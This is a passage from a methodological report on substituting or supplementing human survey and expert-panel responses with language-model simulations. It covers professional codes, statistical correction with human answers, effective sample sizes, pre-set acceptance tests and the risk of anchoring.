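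That makes models useful for finding missing considerations, but it doesn't justify letting them set the weights, because mentioning a view doesn't show how much its holders care about it. A model also doesn't gain the authority to decide just because experts are unrepresentative. If ten experts shouldn't decide on everyone's behalf how bad paraplegia is, the obvious remedy is to ask more people, including people with paraplegia.

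Expert panels have one advantage over models even when they aren't representative. Their members are named people who can declare their interests and, when challenged, explain or withdraw a judgement. A model can also produce an explanation, but it bears no consequences if the judgement is bad, so the organiser has to accept responsibility for it.

### What professional bodies say

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, states in its June 2026 code of ethics that AI-generated responses, including digital twins, are not research participants (AAPOR, 2026). Under the code, anyone who includes them in a purported study of public opinion must identify them as AI-generated. AAPOR also states that words such as "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come mainly from people.

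The same code does allow a parent, guardian or other proxy to provide information for someone who can't consent directly, and that person still counts as a participant. Proxies can be wrong about what the person wants, perhaps more often than a good model. But a guardian has a recognised relationship with the person and can be held responsible for betraying it, which fits the argument that representation requires more than accurate prediction.

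According to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), the association will review its code more often than every five years because AI is changing quickly. It also commissioned a task-force report, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues' *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026). In reading notes on the report, Ricottone lists three uses for simulated respondents: testing a questionnaire before real people see it, filling in missing answers, and replacing respondents altogether. Replacement carries the greatest risk, partly because the simulated answers are too similar to each other.

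In health assessment, NICE's requirement that valuations come from a representative sample of the UK population supports the same conclusion. An agency under such a rule could use a model to draft the survey questions or predict the results, but not to replace the survey.

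## Combining a small human panel with simulated answers

An organiser who can recruit 30 experts but would like 50 can supplement their answers with simulated ones. The organiser uses the experts' answers to correct the model's, which keeps the model's general bias out of the final average. The correction applies only to questions that the experts have answered, and so far the gains have been small.

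### Trusting a simulation or correcting it

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of justifying simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matched people on some questions, then rely on it for similar questions that nobody has answered. In statistical calibration, people also answer the question being studied, and researchers use those answers to correct the model's.

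A model's success on other questions is weaker evidence than it looks. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who checked only the effects already found in people would have missed this. A review of 53 studies comparing models with people found only one that used new scenarios, so memorisation could explain some of the matches in the others.

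A model that gets most individual answers right can still lead to a wrong conclusion if its mistakes are related to what the researcher is studying. In one example that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

An organiser who has to rely on other questions can at least measure how much to trust the simulation. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, start with questions that people have already answered. For each question, they calculate a margin of error from a number of simulated answers, much as a pollster would from real ones. With few answers, the margin is wide and usually includes the human average. As the number grows, the margin shrinks around the model's average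 and starts to exclude the human one. The number of answers at which this happens too often is roughly the number of people the model is worth.

On 385 opinion questions from Pew's surveys, GPT-4o's simulated answers were as informative as answers from about 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to simulate pupils' right and wrong answers, each model's answers were as informative as those from about 20 people or fewer. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, and a poll of 20 has one of about 22 points.

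The estimate that a simulation is worth 58 people is for predicting the average opinion of the American public. It doesn't apply to specialists, so it can't show that a simulation is better than a panel of 12 experts.

### Correcting the simulated average

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of real observations to correct a model's predictions. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) extends it to studies that combine human participants with simulated ones. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation with other kinds of prediction.

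Suppose an agency wants to know how much weight, from 0 to 1, the engineers on a professional register would give to safety when it conflicts with cost.

1. The organiser draws 30 engineers at random and asks them. Their answers average 0.50.
2. The model simulates the same 30 engineers from facts that the register records about everyone, without seeing their answers. The simulated answers average 0.60.
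3. The average human-minus-simulated difference is 0.50 − 0.60, or −0.10.
4. The model simulates many other engineers on the register in the same way. These answers average 0.62.
5. Adding the difference gives a corrected estimate of 0.62 − 0.10, or 0.52.

The estimate is 0.02 higher than the engineers' own average because the simulated answers for these 30 were 0.02 lower than those for the rest of the register. This suggests that the engineers drawn happen to lean slightly towards cost. The simulation contributes only this adjustment. Its general tendency to overstate the weight on safety cancels out because it affects both simulated averages.

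The correction makes the estimate more precise if the differences vary less than the human answers do. Suppose the human answers have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the differences have one of 0.20. The average of 30 human answers then has a standard error of 0.25/√30, or 0.046. With a very large number of simulated profiles, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.20/√30, or 0.037. To get the same precision from people alone, the organiser would need

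30 × (0.25/0.20)²,

or about 47 engineers. This is the effective sample size. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, it falls to about 40 with only 100 simulated profiles.

A poor simulation can make the estimate less precise. The usual remedy is to give the simulated adjustment a weight w:

estimate = human average + w × (simulated average for the others − simulated average for those asked).

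A weight of 1 gives the calculation above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulated answers. With many simulated profiles, the best weight is the covariance of the human and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones. The effective sample size is then n/(1 − r²), where n is the number of people asked and r is the correlation between their answers and the simulated ones. In the example, r is 0.6 and the best weight is 1. If r were only 0.2 and the simulated answers varied as much as the human ones, a weight of 1 would give the 30 engineers an effective sample size of 19, and the best weight, 0.2, would give them one of 31.

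### How much the correction has added

In real surveys, the correction has mostly added little. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested it with four small models on three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the mean error in the simulated averages ranged from 35% to 86%, depending on the simulation method. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight, it fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

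With tuned weights, which averaged between about 0.05 and 0.3, the simulations increased the effective sample size by only 1% to 14%. The organiser would have done almost as well by averaging the 100 human answers alone. With a weight of 1, the effective sample size fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 14% and 73%.

Better models and larger samples may do little to change this. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275 human decisions. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 questions about Americans' opinions and health. For averages, standard machine-learning models trained on survey data raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models raised it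 by less.

The main obstacle is that individual answers are hard to predict. In the Megastudy described earlier, GPT-4.1's answers explained 4.4% of the differences between people, which would make a panel of 30 as informative as one of 31. Answers from the simulated finance chiefs, with past answers in the prompt, explained 38% of the variation, which would make a panel of 30 as informative as one of 48 (though some of that variation was between years). If 61% of the differences between people are stable, as Ahn and colleagues estimated for another dataset, even a perfect simulation would make a panel of 30 only as informative as one of 77.

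A 10% gain is equivalent to adding three experts to a panel of 30. That may be worthwhile when each expert is very expensive, but recruiting three more will often be simpler.

### Where the correction fails

The people who answer have to represent the group the organiser wants to know about. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish between simulating the wrong mix of people and giving the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting the profiles can fix the mix if the panel includes enough of each kind of person, but only human answers can fix wrong answers.

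Tigre and Souto's own correction also adjusts for people who decline to take part. It requires a complete list of everyone invited, a record of who responded, and the responders' answers, and it assumes that people who declined would have answered like similar people who accepted. When Tigre and Souto simulated a survey where whether people responded depended on their answers, the 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

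Self-selection is a serious risk for expert panels. Only nine of the 43 experts approached for the ransomware study took part. If those most worried about AI had been the most willing to join, correcting a simulation with the panel's answers would have biased it towards their view, and adding simulated profiles would not have removed that bias.

The simulated profiles must also come from the same group. If the organiser had simulated made-up engineers instead of those on the register, the adjustment of 0.02 might have reflected only how someone made up the profiles. Many expert fields have no register, so an organiser may have no suitable profiles to simulate.

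Small panels give unstable corrections. With 30 engineers, the 95% interval for the average difference of −0.10 is about ±0.07. With ten it is ±0.14, and with five it is ±0.25. Both of these wider intervals include zero, so the organiser could not tell whether the simulation was too high or too low.

A small panel also makes it hard to choose the weight. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that a tuned correction beats the human average alone only if the correlation between human and simulated answers exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human answers. This assumes that the answers follow a normal distribution, that there are unlimited simulated profiles, and that the organiser uses the same human answers to set the weight and to make the estimate. Using the answers twice also tends to make the margin of error too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20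 observations, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values.

A safer method is to set the weight on one half of the answers and apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2):

| Experts | Correlation needed, using all answers twice | Correlation needed, splitting the answers |
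| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 14 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With six experts and split answers, even a perfect simulation would not help. Estimating the weight also reduces the gain for larger panels. In the engineering example, it would lower the effective sample size from 47 to about 44, even with the less cautious method.

The correction also targets the group's average answer, which may be wrong. If engineers generally underestimate how often dikes fail, the corrected estimate will also be too low, so estimating a factual quantity still requires seed questions.

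Correcting the average also does not restore the missing disagreement. Subtracting 0.10 from every simulated engineer's answer would give the right average, but the answers would still have a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.25. The organiser can apply the same method separately to the share of engineers who hold each position, because a share is also an average. But if only two of the 30 engineers hold a position, the organiser has very little information for correcting its share.

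Correcting simulated answers for the population as a whole can increase the error for some groups within it. When Krsteski and colleagues corrected a simulation of Americans' diets this way, the error fell for six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A group whose answers matter to the decision therefore needs a separate correction, with enough of its own members on the panel.

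### Tuning a simulation on a small pilot

The organiser can use a few human answers to improve the simulation itself, rather than correcting the average afterwards. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Mean*, using a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. They treated 74 people as the pilot and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392.

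They gave the model each person's demographic details and attitudes, with or without five pilot respondents as examples. They also fine-tuned two versions of the small model Qwen3-8B on the whole pilot. One version wrote its answers as text, while the other had an added component that chose directly between the possible answers.

Choi and colleagues scored how well each person could tell true claims from false ones. They then checked whether the simulated and real scores were related in the same way to 12 characteristics, such as age and faith in intuition, whether their distributions matched, and whether the people with high simulated scores also had high real scores.

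| Method | Match with human links (1 is perfect) | Distance between distributions (0 is perfect) | Correlation with individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| No examples, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five examples, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five examples, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, text answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
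| Fine-tuned, added component | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The fine-tuned model with the added component did best on all three measures, but it led clearly only on the distribution. On the other two, asking about one claim at a time without any pilot data did almost as well. The other fine-tuned model did much worse, although both were trained on data from the same 74 people. Each result comes from one pilot sample and one training run, so a different sample or run could change the ranking.

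The best correlation with individuals was only 0.37, which means the simulation explained about 14% of the differences between people. If the organiser used a simulation this good to correct a panel's average, 30 people would give an average about as precise as 33 would without it, and ten would be equivalent to 10.1. The best model was also less reliable for some groups. Its match with the human links fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 among the 215 conservatives, though that sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.65.

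Choi and colleagues also used the 74 pilot answers to correct the averages from the four simulations that had not been fine-tuned. On a four-point scale, the real averages were 2.04 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones. The uncorrected simulated averages ranged from 1.77 to 2.06 for false claims and from 2.98 to 3.45 for true ones. After correction, they ranged from 2.11 to 2.12 and from 3.07 to 3.09. The corrected averages were nearly the same for every simulation, which suggests that they came almost entirely from the 74 people. The correction helped the worst simulation and slightly hurt the best, but an organiser without the other 1,392 answers could not have told the best from the worst.

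Researchers can't use the same people's answers for both tuning and correction. A model that has memorised those answers will reproduce them, so the difference between the human and simulated answers will be close to zero even if the model is badly wrong about everyone else. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between the two tasks, the error was lowest with 200 for tuning and 800 for correction.

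### An acceptance test fixed in advance

Experts may have time for only some of the questions, leaving the simulated panel to answer the rest. The organiser then has to rely on evidence from other questions and should test whether that evidence is good enough. The organiser should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because Cummins's work suggests that a determined organiser can usually find some set-up that passes.

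For a questionnaire with 40 questions and a panel of 30 experts, the test could work like this:

1. Record the exact model version, prompts and evidence, the group the panel should represent, and the decision that depends on it.
2. Choose 12 of the 40 questions at random for the experts to answer. Keep these answers out of the prompts and any tuning.
3. Estimate how far apart two human panels would be, by recruiting a second panel or repeatedly splitting the first in half. Two halves of 15 differ about 1.4 times as much as two full panels of 30, so divide the gap between their averages by √2.
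4. Set a tolerance for each feature of the answers that matters to the decision.
5. Run the simulated panel once on the 12 questions, and reject it if it fails any of the tolerances.

These tolerances are examples, and the organiser should adapt them to the decision:

| Feature | Possible tolerance |
| --- | --- |
| Average | The typical gap from the human average is no larger than the gap between two human panels |
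| Spread | The disagreement ratio averages between 0.8 and 1.25 |
| Ranking | The simulated panel has the same top option as the experts and matches their ranking as well as a second human panel would |
| Minority positions | Every position held by at least 10% of the experts appears, with at least half its real share |

Using the gap between two human panels as the tolerance keeps the test from being unreasonably strict, but it can make the test too lenient. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, two panels of 30 will typically differ by about 0.06. If the estimate is 0.52 and the decision changes at 0.55, a tolerance of 0.06 is too loose. The organiser then needs more experts, because a second human panel of the same size could not settle the decision either.

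Minority positions are hard to test with a small panel. A random panel of 30 has a 4% chance of missing a position that 10% of experts hold, but a panel of 12 has a 28% chance. Organisers of small panels should therefore use this part of the test only to catch obvious omissions.

The simulation should also beat simpler alternatives, such as last year's answers or a basic statistical model. *Plausible but Not Valid* scored 37 language models on how well they reproduced a survey. The best language model scored 0.81, while a statistical model that had seen only other people's answers scored 0.82 and the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

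A simulation that passes on 12 questions can still fail on some of the other 28. If it were wrong on seven of the 40 questions, a random choice of 12 would miss all seven about 6% of the time. A pass is therefore better evidence that the simulation usually works than that it will work on any one question, so the experts should answer crucial questions themselves.

The result applies only to the set-up the organiser tested. Tigre and Souto limit their own checks to one family of questions, model version, prompt, population and time. An update to the model or a change to the evidence is enough reason to repeat the test. Repeating it takes little effort, because the organiser can reuse the experts' answers and, as *Scalable Delphi* points out, every input to a simulated panel is explicit.

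The experts' answers should stay unpublished, or a later model may learn them in training. They also become outdated as experts change their minds. An organiser should set aside a few of the answers beforehand for a final check, in case the prompts have to be adjusted after a failure.

### Uses that leave the answers to people

A simulated panel can be useful even if its answers don't match the experts', as long as people still provide the final answers. The organiser can use it to rehearse the analysis and to pilot the questionnaire, which could have caught the ambiguous question about ransoms before any expert saw it.

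The spread of simulated answers is a bad guide to how many experts to recruit. The number needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so if the simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, an organiser who relies on them will recruit a quarter of the experts needed. *Plausible but Not Valid* recommends a statistical model for this calculation instead.

Simulations can help researchers decide which questions to put to the experts, but they are more useful for finding large effects than for ruling out small ones. In one set of social experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Giarimpampa and colleagues also recommend simulated experts for exploring a subject and generating hypotheses, which includes listing arguments the panel may have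 missed.

A model can also join a human panel as an extra member. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a study by Abels and Lenaerts of groups with 2 to 16 members, in which mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models, probably because the models were individually more accurate and the people were more varied. If adding a model allows a smaller human panel, *Hybrid Panels* (2026) suggests spending at least part of the saving on reaching people who are usually underrepresented.

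All these uses risk anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. An expert who sees a confident, well-written answer from a model may also stop looking for other considerations. The experts should therefore write down their own estimates and reasons first. The organiser can then show them the model's arguments, preferably without its numbers, and let them revise.

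Anchoring would also make the correction too small. Suppose the 30 engineers had seen the model's answers first and moved halfway towards them, from an average of 0.50 to 0.55. The measured difference would be −0.05 instead of −0.10, and the corrected estimate would be 0.57 instead of 0.52. The simulation would look more accurate than it is and might pass the acceptance test as a result. To measure the effect, the organiser can show the model's answer to a random half of the experts before they respond, then compare the two halves' answers.

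Showing people's answers to the model is safer, because the human answers stay independent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. The model's revised answer partly repeats the panel's, so the organiser shouldn't count it as independent support.
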